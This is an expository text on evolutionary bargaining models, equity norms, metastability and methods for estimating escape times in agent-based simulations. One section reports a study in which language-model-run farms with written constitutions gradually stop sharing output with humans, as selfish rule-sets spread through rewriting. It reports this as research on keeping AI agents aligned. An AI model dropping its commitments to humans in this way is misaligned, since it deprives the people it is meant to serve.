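The equity norm is stochastically stable when the memory m and the ratio N/m are both large enough. Axtell and colleagues explain that it takes much longer to undo equal sharing than to undo disorder. The difference comes from the payoffs. In a disordered population, memories already contain a fluctuating mixture of 30s and 70s, and with the right mixture, a few 50s are enough to make an agent demand 50. For example, an agent with a memory of ten that has met four 30s, three 50s and three 70s expects 30 from demanding 30, 35 from demanding 50 and 28 from demanding 70, so it demands 50. In the most favourable mixture, 50s need to make up only about 17 percent of the memory. To undo equal sharing, 70s must make up more than 40 percent of the memory, and they must all come from mistakes because nobody demands 70 on purpose.

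Checking this with an exact count of mistakes is impractical even for a small population. The order of an agent's memories doesn't affect its choice, so ten agents with a memory of ten have 66 relevant memory states each. But the population still has 66¹⁰ states, or more than 10¹⁸, and the path with the fewest mistakes between the two patterns may run through any of them. The long-run result relies instead on a general argument about large m and N/m. It doesn't give a waiting time, which Axtell and colleagues estimated by simulation.

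### How long the disorder lasts

In one run with 100 agents, a memory of ten and ε = 0.2, the population came close to equal sharing within 80 periods. From a different starting state, it was in the fractious regime after 150 periods and stayed there for more than 10⁹ periods.

Smaller populations made it possible to measure the average wait before a disordered population reached equal sharing. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, the wait was more than 10⁵ periods for a memory of 13 and about 10⁶ for a memory of 18. It grew exponentially with memory length and, at a fixed memory of ten, with the number of agents. These runs test the long-run theory outside its stated conditions, because N/m is below one for ten agents with a memory of 13.

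The growth in waiting time with population size may partly reflect how Axtell and colleagues defined arrival. They counted a population as having arrived at equal sharing when 50s made up at least a share 1 − ε of every agent's memory. With a memory of ten and ε = 0.1, each agent needs nine 50s out of ten. A settled population of ten agents meets this condition in about one period in five. But among 100 agents, somebody nearly always remembers at least two recent mistakes, so a settled population meets it in only about one period in 3.6 million. If the measurements for larger populations used the same condition, they include both the time needed to leave the disorder and the time until every agent's memory meets the condition at once. The condition alone could produce waits of millions of periods, but not of a billion.

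Other learning rules can lead to much shorter waits. In a different bargaining model, Nax (2015) finds that the expected wait for nearly equal splits is quadratic, not exponential.

### Broken ergodicity

A process is *ergodic* if its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. The bargaining model is ergodic for any positive ε, but a population that starts in disorder may remain there for as long as anyone could observe it. Axtell and colleagues call this *broken ergodicity*, a term from physics. A system shows it over a given span of time if it very probably stays within some region of its states for the whole span.

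If a change of regime takes W periods on average, the chance of one within a much shorter lifetime of T periods is about T/W. Axtell and colleagues treat ergodicity as effectively broken when this chance is below some small threshold, such as one in a thousand. For the ten agents with a memory of 18, W is about a million, so at that threshold ergodicity is effectively broken for any lifetime under 1,000 periods. They add that a million interactions per agent is not realistic for a human society.

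Under this test, whether ergodicity is broken depends on the time horizon. The same ten agents count as ergodic over a hundred million periods, and equal sharing is the right prediction for that span.

### Classes based on meaningless tags

In a second version of the model, half of the agents carry a dark tag and half a light one. The tags make no difference to what agents can do, but agents remember their opponents' tags and treat dark and light opponents according to their separate experience with each. The long-run theory again selects equal sharing, both within and between the groups. The simulations used 50 agents of each type, a memory of 20 and ε = 0.2. Four runs from different random starting states developed as follows:

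| Periods | Within the groups | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal sharing in both | Equal sharing |
| 150 | Equal sharing among the dark agents, disorder among the light | Equal sharing |
| 225 | Equal sharing in both | Dark agents demand 70, light agents 30 |
| 260 | Equal sharing among the dark agents, disorder among the light | Dark agents dominate |

The last two runs produced what Axtell and colleagues call classes. Light agents expect dark ones to demand 70, so their best reply is 30. Dark agents expect light ones to demand 30, so they continue to demand 70. All the agents respond sensibly to experience, although the original difference between the groups arose by chance. The four runs are examples of possible outcomes and don't measure how often each occurs.

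Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long the class regimes lasted, because changes to equal sharing were too rare to study systematically, even with ten agents of each type, a memory of ten and ε = 0.1. Some disordered populations, by contrast, had reached equal sharing in about a thousand periods.

The payoffs may explain this difference. A dark agent who has met only light agents demanding 30 continues to demand 70 until more than two sevenths (29 percent) of those memories are of demands for 50, all of which have to be mistakes. This threshold is higher than the 17 percent that can be enough in a disordered population, where chance also supplies a suitable mix of the other demands. It is lower than the 40 percent needed to dislodge equal sharing, which fits the long-run prediction. These thresholds apply to single agents, but a whole group changes only when many agents cross them.

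The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) summarizes the model by its long-run result, an equity norm without class distinctions. The same model supports a very different conclusion about the next few hundred interactions.

### Does the disorder depend on how agents learn?

Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, keeps the bargaining game but replaces the rules for memory and mistakes. For each of the three demands, an agent keeps a running total of what that demand has earned. The total shrinks by a fraction γ with every game, so older profits count for less. The agent then chooses among the demands by a logit rule, where β sets how strongly the agent favours the most profitable one.

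In simulations with 100 agents, this model never produced the fractious regime, even when Weisbuch searched for it. Agents became attached to one demand and rarely changed it. Weisbuch suspects that the constant rate of random demands in the original model caused the oscillation between 30 and 70. Since the new model also changes what agents remember, comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the random demands.

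Weisbuch found the class regime among tagged agents only when the starting state already leaned towards inequality. Neutral random starts never led to it. Weisbuch therefore concludes that the model explains why discrimination persists once wars or invasions have created it, but not how classes emerge. In both this model and that of Axtell and colleagues, a class regime can maintain itself for a long time, but Axtell and colleagues also reached class regimes from random starts.

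Weisbuch describes the class regime as an attractor, unlike the long-lasting transients of the original model. This is accurate for the deterministic approximation, but in a finite population with logit choice the regime is at most metastable. Weisbuch's later work on a lattice supports this reading.

### Bargaining with neighbours

Axtell and colleagues expected that interaction among neighbours could make the wait depend much less on population size, as it does for coordination on a ring. Poza, Santos and colleagues placed 100 tagged agents at random on a 10 by 10 grid whose opposite edges join, in *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* (2011). Each agent played with its eight neighbours. The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, for up to 30,000 periods each.

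About 81 percent of the runs reached a combination of the regimes known from the well-mixed model. In some of the others, the random placement had cut a few agents off from the rest of their group, and the separate parts had settled into different regimes. Counting these runs raised the total to more than 89 percent.

In the remaining runs, agents of the same type formed clusters with many links inside and few links between them, and each cluster could keep its own regime. Agents on the border between clusters met both kinds of behaviour and sometimes changed their demands, but they played mostly within their own cluster, so they seldom passed on the neighbouring regime. To test this explanation, Poza and colleagues used an algorithm that identifies such clusters from the links alone. Nearly 92 percent of agents in the unexplained cases either behaved like the rest of their cluster or were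 on its border. More than 60 percent of the clusters fitted the explanation without exception.

The grid was not the only change to the model. Poza and colleagues also gave their agents a simpler decision rule, the *mode rule*. An agent looks for the most frequent demand in its memory and plays the best reply to that demand alone, ignoring the others. This changes the thresholds for leaving each regime:

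| Regime | What must change in one agent's memory | Original rule | Mode rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | Share of 70s | More than 40% | About half |
| Classes | Share of 50s remembered by a dominant agent | More than 29% | About half |
| Disorder | Share of 50s, in the most favourable mixture | About 17% | About a third |

Under the original rule, equal sharing was harder to dislodge than a class regime. The mode rule removes that advantage, at least for a single agent, and also makes disorder harder to leave. Poza and colleagues report that unequal regimes appeared more often with their rule. They also set ε at 0.01, a twentieth of the level Axtell and colleagues used in their tagged runs, which makes every regime last longer. Their evidence that clusters can sustain different regimes is good, because it compares agents within the same simulations. But differences between the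 two studies in how often each regime occurs could come from the grid, the rule or the lower noise.

The percentages also show only whether runs reached a known regime, not how long it would have lasted, because each run stopped as soon as it met the conditions for one.

The type of network matters too. In *Evolution of Equity Norms in Small-World Networks*, Santos, Poza and colleagues (2012) compared networks ranging from regular rings to random ones. Regular networks favoured equal sharing, while less structured ones allowed fractious regimes to appear.

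In *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, Weisbuch (2018) offers an explanation based on loops in the network. An agent who demands 70 does best when all its neighbours demand 30. Demands of 70 and 30 can alternate around a loop of four agents, but in a triangle at least one link must join two agents with the same demand. Networks with many triangles, such as the rings that Santos and colleagues studied, therefore make unequal patterns less profitable.

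Weisbuch's own simulations combine the grid with the learning rule from the 2017 paper. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, agents who demand 70 and agents who demand 30 can form a stable chessboard pattern. Inequality then appears without any tags, next to areas where everyone demands 50. With γ = 0.1, the outcome depends on β in this way:

- Below about 0.5, agents have no clear preference and choose almost at random.
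- Between about 0.5 and 1.5, everyone demands 50.
- Above about 1.5, areas of equal sharing and chessboard patterns can exist side by side, and the starting state determines how much space each takes up.

In the middle range, noise is strong enough to break up the unequal patterns but not strong enough to prevent agents from coordinating. Moderate logit noise had a similar effect in the A/B game, where it kept the population from getting stuck at the inferior convention.

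The upper boundary rises if the simulation runs longer. At 200,000 games per agent, equal sharing prevailed up to a β of about 1.4. The limit was 1.6 with 2 million games and 1.8 with 20 million. Weisbuch concludes that equal sharing is the most stable pattern and would prevail if the game continued forever. The chessboards near the boundary are thus metastable, and a researcher who stops after 200,000 games would classify some of them as permanent. If the boundary kept moving at the same pace, the chessboards at β = 2 would last for something like 200 million games per agent, far more than the 29,200 a person would play at one game a day for 80 years.

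### Farms run by language models

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents that depend on trade with one another can get each other to keep sharing with humans, even though sharing slows their own growth. The paper compares the predictions of evolutionary theory with the behavior of agents whose rules are written in ordinary language.

The simulation has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A language model makes the decisions for each farm, guided by a *constitution*, a list of at most ten short principles. Each round goes as follows:

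1. Every farm chooses between two kinds of seed.
2. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm. They see each other's constitutions and produce beer only if both agree to trade.
3. Each farm decides what share of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
4. A quarter of the farms, on average, have one randomly chosen principle rewritten from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. The language model then revises every constitution as a whole.
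5. New farms replace 40 of the 100. Each copies the constitution of an existing farm, and a farm's chance of supplying it is proportional to its investment.

Chassang first compared three constitutions. *Altruists* return at least half of their beer to humans and trade with anyone. *Altruistic enforcers* return the same share but refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to returning at least 40 percent. *Norm enforcers* do the same, and also require their partners to refuse such farms and to impose a similar requirement on their own partners.

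Under the replicator equation, the first two types, altruists and enforcers, are not evolutionarily stable. Altruists lose to selfish farms, which keep their beer. Enforcers can resist selfish farms, but they trade with agents that share without enforcing anything as readily as with other enforcers. Nothing removes such agents, so enforcement can decline until selfishness becomes advantageous. Norm enforcers are evolutionarily stable because they treat any weakening of the rule as a violation.

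For each constitution, Chassang ran ten simulations of 100 rounds in which all the farms started with it. OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna made the decisions. The alignment share is the percentage of all beer produced during a run that went to humans. The table includes a fourth type, *pragmatic norm enforcers*, which Chassang designed after the first three had failed:

| Starting constitution | Alignment share (standard error) | Beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
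|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% (0.7) | 2,371 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% (1.2) | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% (1.9) | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% (1.6) | 4,334 | 77% |

The replicator equation correctly predicted that altruism would erode fastest, but the supposedly stable norm enforcers collapsed too. In rounds 80 to 100, all three original constitutions had an alignment share of about 6 percent. Norm enforcers sent humans hardly more beer in total than altruistic enforcers did, because they rejected so many trades. Farms kept refusing trades after most of the sharing had disappeared.

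### The long-run formula and the speed of the collapse

Chassang uses stochastic stability to explain why norm enforcers fail. Suppose every farm is either an enforcer, which sends a share s of its beer to humans, or selfish, which sends none. The two types don't trade with each other. When a fraction u of farms is selfish, a selfish farm invests u on average and an enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − u). With s = ½, these payoffs are half those in the A/B game, with selfish farms in the role of A. Enforcers resist invasion as long as less than one third of the farms are selfish, but selfish farms take over in the very long run.

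For one replacement at a time, the fixation formula of the Moran process has a simple solution here. With k selfish farms among N, the fitness ratio is (1 − s)(N − k)/k. The sum in the formula then follows from the binomial theorem, and the chances of a takeover by a single mutant are

selfish farm among enforcers: 1/(2 − s)^(N−1)

enforcer among selfish farms: [(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N−1).

As mutations become rare, the ratio of the time the population spends all-enforcer to the time it spends all-selfish approaches (1 − s)^(N−1), which goes to zero as the population grows. Chassang argues this result helps explain the collapse in the simulations.

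The long-run theory explains the direction of change but not its speed. Chassang does not put the experiment's numbers into the formula. With s = ½ and N = 100, a single selfish farm takes over with probability 1/1.5⁹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A run contains about 2,500 rewritten principles. Even if each rewrite created a selfish farm with an independent chance of taking over, the expected number of takeovers per run would be about 10⁻¹⁴. Treating the 50 farms of each crop as a separate population raises this only to about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Yet the norms collapsed within 100 rounds. About 25 farms had a principle rewritten in every round, which is far too many for the rare-mutation method to apply.

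Frequent mutation is a more plausible mechanism because it does not require an improbable takeover. A simple extension of the two-type model, which is not in Chassang's paper, shows how it could work. Suppose that 40 percent of the farms in a large population are replaced each round according to investment, and that a fixed share of the enforcers then turns selfish. If this share is below about 4.3 percent per round, selection keeps selfish farms in the minority. Above that threshold, the population has no resting point with selfish farms in the minority. At 5 percent, selfish farms become the majority after about 30 rounds, and at 7.5 percent after about 12. If a quarter of the farms have a principle rewritten each round, about one rewrite in six would have to turn an enforcer selfish to reach the threshold.

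The experiment doesn't show whether rewriting was that harmful. Many farms weakened their commitments gradually, and even late in the runs many constitutions still mentioned sharing. Enforcers also accept partners who promise only 40 percent, so a farm can lower its share from 50 to 40 percent without losing any trade. Chassang notes that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it exactly, which makes steady weakening likely.

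### Testing pragmatic enforcement

The stochastic analysis helped in designing a better rule. Norm enforcers do worst in the minority, because they still give beer away and refuse most trades. Chassang therefore considers pragmatic enforcers, who apply their rules only when there are enough of them. In the theoretical version, they behave exactly like selfish farms when they are rare, begin to exclude others once they make up at least half the population, and start sharing at a higher threshold. If that threshold is at least 1/(2 − s), where s is now their maximum share, they never do worse than selfish farms. Chassang proves that with two types and very rare mutations, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time.

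With 100 farms and s = ½, a single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. For a pragmatic enforcer, who starts excluding others at 50 percent and sharing at 85 percent, the same formula gives a probability of about 1 in 56. Selection doesn't oppose pragmatic enforcers while they are rare, so their numbers can rise by chance to the point where exclusion begins to help.

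In the experiment, pragmatic farms learned the average share of beer that humans had received in the previous round, but they could not observe the full mix of constitutions. They relaxed their trading rules when that share was below 40 percent. They also returned 30 percent, rather than zero, when their partner did not commit to sharing. The pragmatic constitution delivered more beer to humans than either kind of unconditional enforcement. Its alignment share was also higher throughout the runs, but it still declined.

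Frequent mutation could explain the decline here as well. In the extended two-type model, with Chassang's illustrative thresholds, pragmatic farms keep their majority as long as no more than about 7.6 percent of them turn selfish per round, nearly twice the limit for norm enforcers. But at a rate of 5 percent, they make up only about 86 percent of the population, just above the threshold for sharing, and give humans about 5 percent of their beer. They survive largely because they give away so little.

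The two constitutions also differ in more than the conditional rule. The pragmatic constitution mentions returning beer to humans in three principles, the altruist constitution in only one. If a random rewrite removes one of the three mentions, the other two may still prompt the language model to share. A control constitution with three such mentions but unconditional rules would separate this effect from the strategic advantage of pragmatism.

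Pragmatic enforcers did best with other language models too. In ten runs per constitution with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the alignment shares were 17 percent for altruists, 25 for altruistic enforcers, 27 for norm enforcers and 34 for pragmatic enforcers. Chassang also ran gpt-5-mini once per constitution under each of two rewriting schemes. Pragmatic enforcers led under both, with 42 and 40 percent. Norm enforcers were ahead of altruistic enforcers under the first scheme, with 30 percent against 22, but behind them under the second, with 26 against 29. The second scheme rewrote only principles already in use, but chance could also explain the reversal, since each share comes from a single run.

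## Reading simulation runs and choosing the prediction that applies

Anyone who stopped Weisbuch's simulation after 200,000 games per agent would have thought its chessboard patterns were permanent. Modellers can usually avoid such mistakes by working out how much they can conclude from a set of runs, then comparing the period they care about with how long the population takes to change.

### Many short runs or one long run

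Reading a simulation run starts with converting the program's steps into revisions per agent. The simulated model in *Analysis of these models* gives each agent a 1 percent chance to revise in every step, so 100 steps produce an average of one revision per agent, whatever the population size. The mathematical version of the same model has one revision per step, so a population of 1,000 needs 1,000 steps for the same average. For that population, a run of 10,000 steps therefore means about 100 revisions per agent in the simulated model and 10 in the mathematical version.

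Many short runs show how likely each outcome is at a given date, while one long run shows how a single population divides its time. Their results can differ greatly even when they take the same amount of computing. Suppose ten A/B agents start at B, all revise in every period, and make mistakes 5 percent of the time. They take 972 periods on average to leave B. In 1,000 runs of 100 periods each, about 98 populations will have moved to A by the end. A single run of 100,000 periods will spend about 99 percent of its time at A.

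Schwartz and Kirstein (2022), in *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia*, call these two quantities the ensemble average and the time average. In an ergodic process, the two averages agree once the runs are long enough. In two financial market models, Schwartz and Kirstein found that most of the statistics they examined would take infeasibly long to converge.

The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021), in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, criticise choosing a round number of runs without a reason. They cite a review of 55 agent-based models that found most were statistically inadequate, mainly because they had too few runs. Their program adds runs until the confidence interval is as narrow as the user wants. They applied it to a model of an economy whose original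 study used 100 runs for every date. Some dates needed only 42 runs, and others needed up to 378.

### What runs without a transition prove

If a simulated population never leaves its convention, the runs still put an upper limit on how often it does so. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. At this probability p, a record without any events would have only a 5 percent chance:

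(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a simulation runs for a million periods without a transition, the transition rate is below about 3 per million periods, with 95 percent confidence. The chance of a transition in the next 10,000 periods is then at most about 3 percent, so the run supports a short-term forecast. The waiting time is much less certain and could be 400,000 periods or 10¹⁹.

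The rule assumes a constant rate, which is reasonable if the population has settled into one state and a transition is quick compared with the wait for it (Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde, 2009, *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations*). The escape times then follow an exponential distribution.

A large A/B population that makes logit choices with an initial error rate of 5 percent violates this assumption. It drifts steadily from B towards A and reaches a majority at A after about 13 revisions per agent. A researcher who ran 100,000 simulations of 10 revisions per agent would accumulate a million revisions per agent without seeing such a majority. The rule would put the escape rate below 3 per million, even though every run was about to cross. Researchers can guard against this error by discarding the settling period, making some runs much longer than the rest and checking that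 escapes are no more common late in a run than early.

When the crossing rate is constant, many short runs together can measure an average wait much longer than any single run. The 1,000 runs with ten agents produce about 98 crossings in about 95,000 periods, counting each run only until it crosses. The estimated wait is therefore 95,000/98, or about 970 periods. The relative error of an estimate based on k crossings is roughly 1/√k, which is about 10 percent here.

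### Estimating the escape time

Runs of the A/B game can start from opposite states, half with 20 percent at A and half with 60 percent. If the two groups still differ at the horizon, the starting state matters for the forecast. Agreement is weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, because the population may have other basins of attraction that neither group entered. Two starting states are too few on a network with many stable patchworks.

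**Vary the population size.** Adams, Sander and Ziff (2010), in *The Barrier Method*, give the general form of the escape time from a metastable state as g(N) × exp(NW), where W measures the height of the barrier and g changes slowly with N. The logarithm of the escape time then rises almost in a straight line with population size. One can measure it in small populations and extend the line. For A/B agents who all revise at once with 5 percent mistakes, the exact waits to leave B are:

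| Agents | Mistakes needed | Average wait (periods) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1,556 | – |
| 12 | 5 | 5,436 | 3.49 times |
| 15 | 6 | 18,940 | 3.48 times |
| 18 | 7 | 65,670 | 3.47 times |
| 21 | 8 | 226,700 | 3.45 times |

All of these waits are short enough to simulate. If every further three agents also multiplied the wait by 3.45, a population of 99 would take 2.2 × 10¹⁹ periods. The exact figure is 1.1 × 10¹⁹, so the extrapolation is off by a factor of two over almost fourteen orders of magnitude. The table uses only multiples of three because the tipping point is one third, and other sizes make the line uneven. For example, ten agents leave B sooner than nine because both groups need four mistakes and ten agents have more ways to make them. If the logarithm of the escape time levels off as the population grows, as it does on a ring, a large population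 isn't trapped.

Population size can also change the stationary distribution itself, as it did for imitators in the Hawk–Dove game, so a small population's distribution may be a poor guide to a large one's.

With uniform mistakes, one can estimate how many mistakes an escape takes by lowering the mistake rate and measuring how much longer the wait becomes. For ten agents choosing between A and B, halving the mistake rate from 10 to 5 percent makes the wait to leave B 12.4 times as long. The next two halvings multiply it by 14.2 and 15.1. These factors approach 16, or 2⁴, because an escape takes four mistakes. For logit choice, one can plot the logarithm of the wait against 1/η instead.

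Extrapolating from high noise is risky because the noise may have removed the trap altogether. In the A/B game with logit choice, the trap exists only if the initial error rate is below about 4.3 percent. Runs at 5 and 6 percent would have short waits, which can't be used to predict what happens at 2 percent.

For a small population with two strategies, one can calculate the ultralong run exactly instead of simulating it. Squaring the matrix of transition probabilities thirty times gives the probabilities over more than a billion revisions. Exact results are also a good test of the simulation code.

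This method soon becomes impractical. Four strategies and 1,000 agents already make 167,668,501 possible states in a well-mixed population. On a network, the model usually has to be much smaller. In *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models*, Helfmann, Heitzig and colleagues (2021) study ten agents in two tightly connected blocks. Each agent is active or inactive and tends to switch when at least half its neighbours are in the opposite state. This gives 1,024 states, few enough for direct computation. The population spends most of its time in four regions, one for each combination of active and inactive majorities in the two blocks. When one block switches, the other often follows.

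### Tests of stationarity and ergodicity

Many agent-based models are too complicated for exact solutions, so researchers use statistical tests on a run to judge whether the process has become *stationary*, meaning that its statistical properties, such as its average, no longer change over time. Vandin and colleagues describe a test that divides a long run into windows and checks whether the window averages form a random sequence. If the averages drift upwards, early windows will mostly lie below the overall average and late ones above it.

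Vandin and colleagues developed an automatic procedure that also tests for ergodicity:

1. Divide one run into 128 batches of 16 steps each and calculate the average of each batch, ignoring the first four.
2. Test whether the batch averages are roughly normally distributed and whether neighbouring averages are nearly uncorrelated. If not, double the length of the batches and repeat.
3. Once both tests succeed, treat everything up to that point as the settling period. Estimate the long-run average in two ways, from one long run and from many separate runs, each without its settling period.
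4. Compare the two estimates. A large difference is evidence that the process isn't ergodic, perhaps because each run stays near one of several equilibria.
5. If the estimates agree, check that the averages of the separate runs are also roughly normally distributed.

A reanalysis of a published prediction market model found that the original study had misjudged how long the model takes to settle and had drawn wrong conclusions about the traders' wealth. The new estimates matched later mathematical results for the model.

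These tests can still miss a metastable regime. If 100 A/B agents with uniform mistakes start at B, they will stay there in every run of feasible length. The batch averages will look stationary, and the long run and the separate runs will both average about 5 percent at A. The tests will pass, although the true long-run average is about 95 percent. If half of the separate runs start at A instead, their combined average will be about 50 percent, which differs from the long run's average. The test will then indicate that the process isn't ergodic. The process is mathematically ergodic, but it won't behave that way over any realistic horizon.

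Schwartz and Kirstein report that other researchers obtained conflicting results from common ergodicity tests and concluded that the tests were unreliable. Even if a test on simulated data can detect that the starting state still matters, it cannot detect a basin that no run has visited.

Some reversals appear only in much longer runs. Robert Axelrod ran his model of social norms for 100 generations and found that a norm could become established if people also punished those who failed to punish violators. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) obtained the opposite results by running the model longer or changing some parameters slightly. In runs of a million generations, a chance sequence of mutations eventually destroys the norm.

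### Sampling rare transitions

When an escape takes too long to simulate and the model is too large to solve, the modeller can break the escape into steps that are common enough to simulate. In *forward flux sampling*, the modeller chooses a measure of progress, such as the number of A-players, and marks several levels between the old convention and the new one. The modeller first runs an ordinary simulation to measure how often the population reaches the first level, then starts many short trials from there and counts how many reach the next level before falling back to the old convention. The next trials start from the states where the successful ones ended. Multiplying the first frequency by the fraction of trials that succeed at each stage gives the rate of escape.

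Take the 100 A/B agents from the beginning, who revise one at a time and make mistakes 5 percent of the time. Near B, the number of A-players climbs from five to ten about once every 1,430 revisions. If each additional A-player counts as a level, 24 stages lead from ten to 34. The chance of reaching the next level before falling back to five is 52 percent at the first stage and 11 percent at the last. All 24 chances multiplied together give 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The average wait is therefore

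1,430 / (4.7 × 10⁻¹⁷) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ revisions,

which agrees with the direct calculation. With 10,000 trials per stage, the error would be about 10 percent, and the trials would take tens of millions of revisions in total.

Allen and colleagues stress that the method leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged and doesn't require knowing the stationary distribution in advance. It therefore suits most evolutionary models, whose stationary distributions have no simple formula. *Computing stationary distributions in equilibrium and non-equilibrium systems with Forward Flux Sampling* (2009) extends the method to estimate those distributions.

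Adams and colleagues tested forward flux sampling on a simple model of a disease that persists for a long time before dying out by chance. With 300 people, extinction takes about 4 × 10²⁴ units of time on average. For populations of 20 to 200, forward flux sampling matched the exact results within statistical error, and its computing time grew only as roughly the cube of population size. Their own method, which adds up transition times between levels instead of multiplying probabilities, was similarly accurate and faster. It also works better when there are metastable states along the way, because a trial that falls back doesn't have to return all the way to the start.

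The measure of progress is harder to choose on a network. Nine A-players in a three-by-three block on a grid are much more likely to spread A than nine isolated ones, but the number of A-players is the same in both cases. The ideal measure is the *committor*, the probability of reaching the new convention before returning to the old one. Helfmann and colleagues use it to identify the paths populations usually take when they switch, but exact calculation is feasible only for small models.

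Sun, Moody and Barthel (2026), in *Rare-event sampling for stochastic dynamics in network systems using cluster updates*, warn that a single measure of progress can hide obstacles on large, irregular networks, so the trials may get stuck. *Conditional-path Monte Carlo for rare stochastic dynamics on networks* (2026) adds that many of the copied trials can descend from the same few ancestors, so thousands of trials may contain little independent information.

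Sun and colleagues propose altering whole histories instead. Their method starts with a history in which the rare event happens, then repeatedly changes large connected parts of it while keeping the event. On a network of 8,623 people, the method closely reproduced the average course of epidemics that occurred in only about one in a thousand ordinary simulations. Applying it to a coordination game would require new rules for altering histories, because an agent's choice in such a game depends on several neighbours at once.

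### Does a simulation show only its own parameter values?

Game theorists sometimes object that a simulation concerns only the parameter values the researcher has chosen, and that seeing an outcome in many runs doesn't prove it must always occur. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2018), in *An Introduction to ABED*, a guide to their software for simulating evolutionary games, accept that simulations can't prove theorems. They reply that theorems often describe limits, such as an infinite population, while real populations are finite and sometimes small. They argue that simulations can test whether a result still holds at realistic values, much as econometricians check how methods justified for very large samples perform in small ones.

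Simulations can also test assumptions that theorists make mainly for convenience. For example, most models assume that agents know the expected payoff of each strategy, whereas real people often know only the results of a few encounters. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest simulating more realistic rules to see whether the conclusions still hold and to find new results that may be worth proving.

The objection is still a good reason not to generalise from one set of values. Spatial cooperation disappeared in Nowak and May's model when agents revised one at a time with the payoff unchanged, and small changes in the parameters altered Axelrod's result. But a limit theorem doesn't show what happens at particular values either. The theorem for the A/B game selects A whether there are ten agents or a million, although only the population of ten is likely to reach A from B. To forecast what one population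 will do, a simulation with that population's values may be what is needed.

### Comparing three times

To decide which prediction applies, one needs three times, all in revisions per agent:

- The *settling time* is how long the population takes to approach an equilibrium or a lasting pattern from its starting state. The mean dynamic or a few short runs will usually show it.
- The *escape time* is the average wait to leave a basin of attraction. Each basin has its own.
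- The *horizon* is how long the forecast has to cover.

| Horizon | What to use |
|---|---|
| Below the settling time | The starting state, with the mean dynamic for any early movement |
| Between the settling time and the escape time | The equilibrium that the mean dynamic leads to from the start, or the metastable regime that simulations show |
| Close to the escape time | The probability that the population has left by time t, which is 1 − exp(−t/W) for an average wait W |
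| Well above all escape times | The stationary distribution at the actual noise level |

The last condition is stricter than necessary for some questions. With two basins, the probability of finding the population in each approaches its long-run value at a rate of 1/W₁ + 1/W₂, so the shorter escape time determines the speed. The ten agents leave B after 972 periods on average and A after 12 million, so after 10,000 periods they are almost certain to be at A, wherever they started. But measuring how they divide their time between A and B from a single run takes far more than 12 million periods. With more than two basins, the slowest necessary move can delay convergence even if most escapes are quick.

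Four further checks can change the result:

- **Revision rule.** Repeat the calculation with another plausible rule. It matters especially whether people become more willing to try an alternative as it spreads, and whether they observe everyone or only a few others.
- **Network.** Use the actual pattern of contacts if possible, not just the average number of neighbours.
- **Mutation rate.** If agents imitate, use the rare-mutation method only if the time between mutations is much longer than a takeover or a mixture lasts.
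- **Constant payoffs.** Estimate how long the payoffs, the available strategies and the population will stay roughly the same. If that is shorter than the horizon, the forecast has to include the changes.

### Ten colleagues choosing a file format

Suppose ten colleagues exchange files in an old format, B, although a new format, A, would be better. Their payoffs are those of the A/B game. Every working day, each of them has a 95 percent chance of choosing the format that is better given what the group used the day before, and a 5 percent chance of choosing the other one.

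The settling time is about a day. The average wait to leave B is 972 working days, or just under four years, and the average wait to leave A is about 48,000 years. The chance that the group has switched to A is 6 percent after three months, 40 percent after two years and 92 percent after ten years. The old format, B, is therefore a good prediction for the next few months, and the long-run theory's prediction, A, is a good one for ten years from now. At two years, the best forecast is a 40 percent chance that the group has switched.

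If the colleagues reconsider one at a time, about once a month each, the average wait for a switch is 314 months, or 26 years, and the chance of a switch within two years is only about 7 percent. If they instead make logit choices with an initial error rate of 5 percent and reconsider daily, the group will probably switch within weeks. Forecasting the outcome therefore requires knowing how often people really reconsider, and whether one colleague's switch makes others more willing to experiment. A ten-year forecast also assumes that the same people will still be choosing between the same two formats, which is doubtful for software.

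### A clustered network of 1,000 people

Now suppose 1,000 people work in 100 teams of ten. Each person exchanges files with their nine teammates and one member of another team. People reconsider their choices one at a time, each about once a week, and make mistakes 5 percent of the time. With the same payoffs, A is the better choice for anyone when at least four of their ten contacts use it.

If a team starts at B and its outside contacts all stay with B, the formula for a count that moves by single steps gives an average of about 500 revisions per agent until five members use A. The rest usually follow. If all the outside contacts use A, the average falls to about 56 revisions per agent. A team at A stays there much longer, for about 170,000 revisions per agent even if all its outside contacts use B.

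The first of the hundred teams usually switches within ten weeks. After a year, roughly a tenth of the teams will use A and the rest B, so the right prediction is a metastable patchwork. After ten years, at least 63 percent of the teams should have switched, and probably many more, since each team that switches makes it easier for others. The long-run prediction becomes accurate within a few decades. In a well-mixed population of 1,000, the wait would be more than 10¹⁷⁰ revisions per agent.

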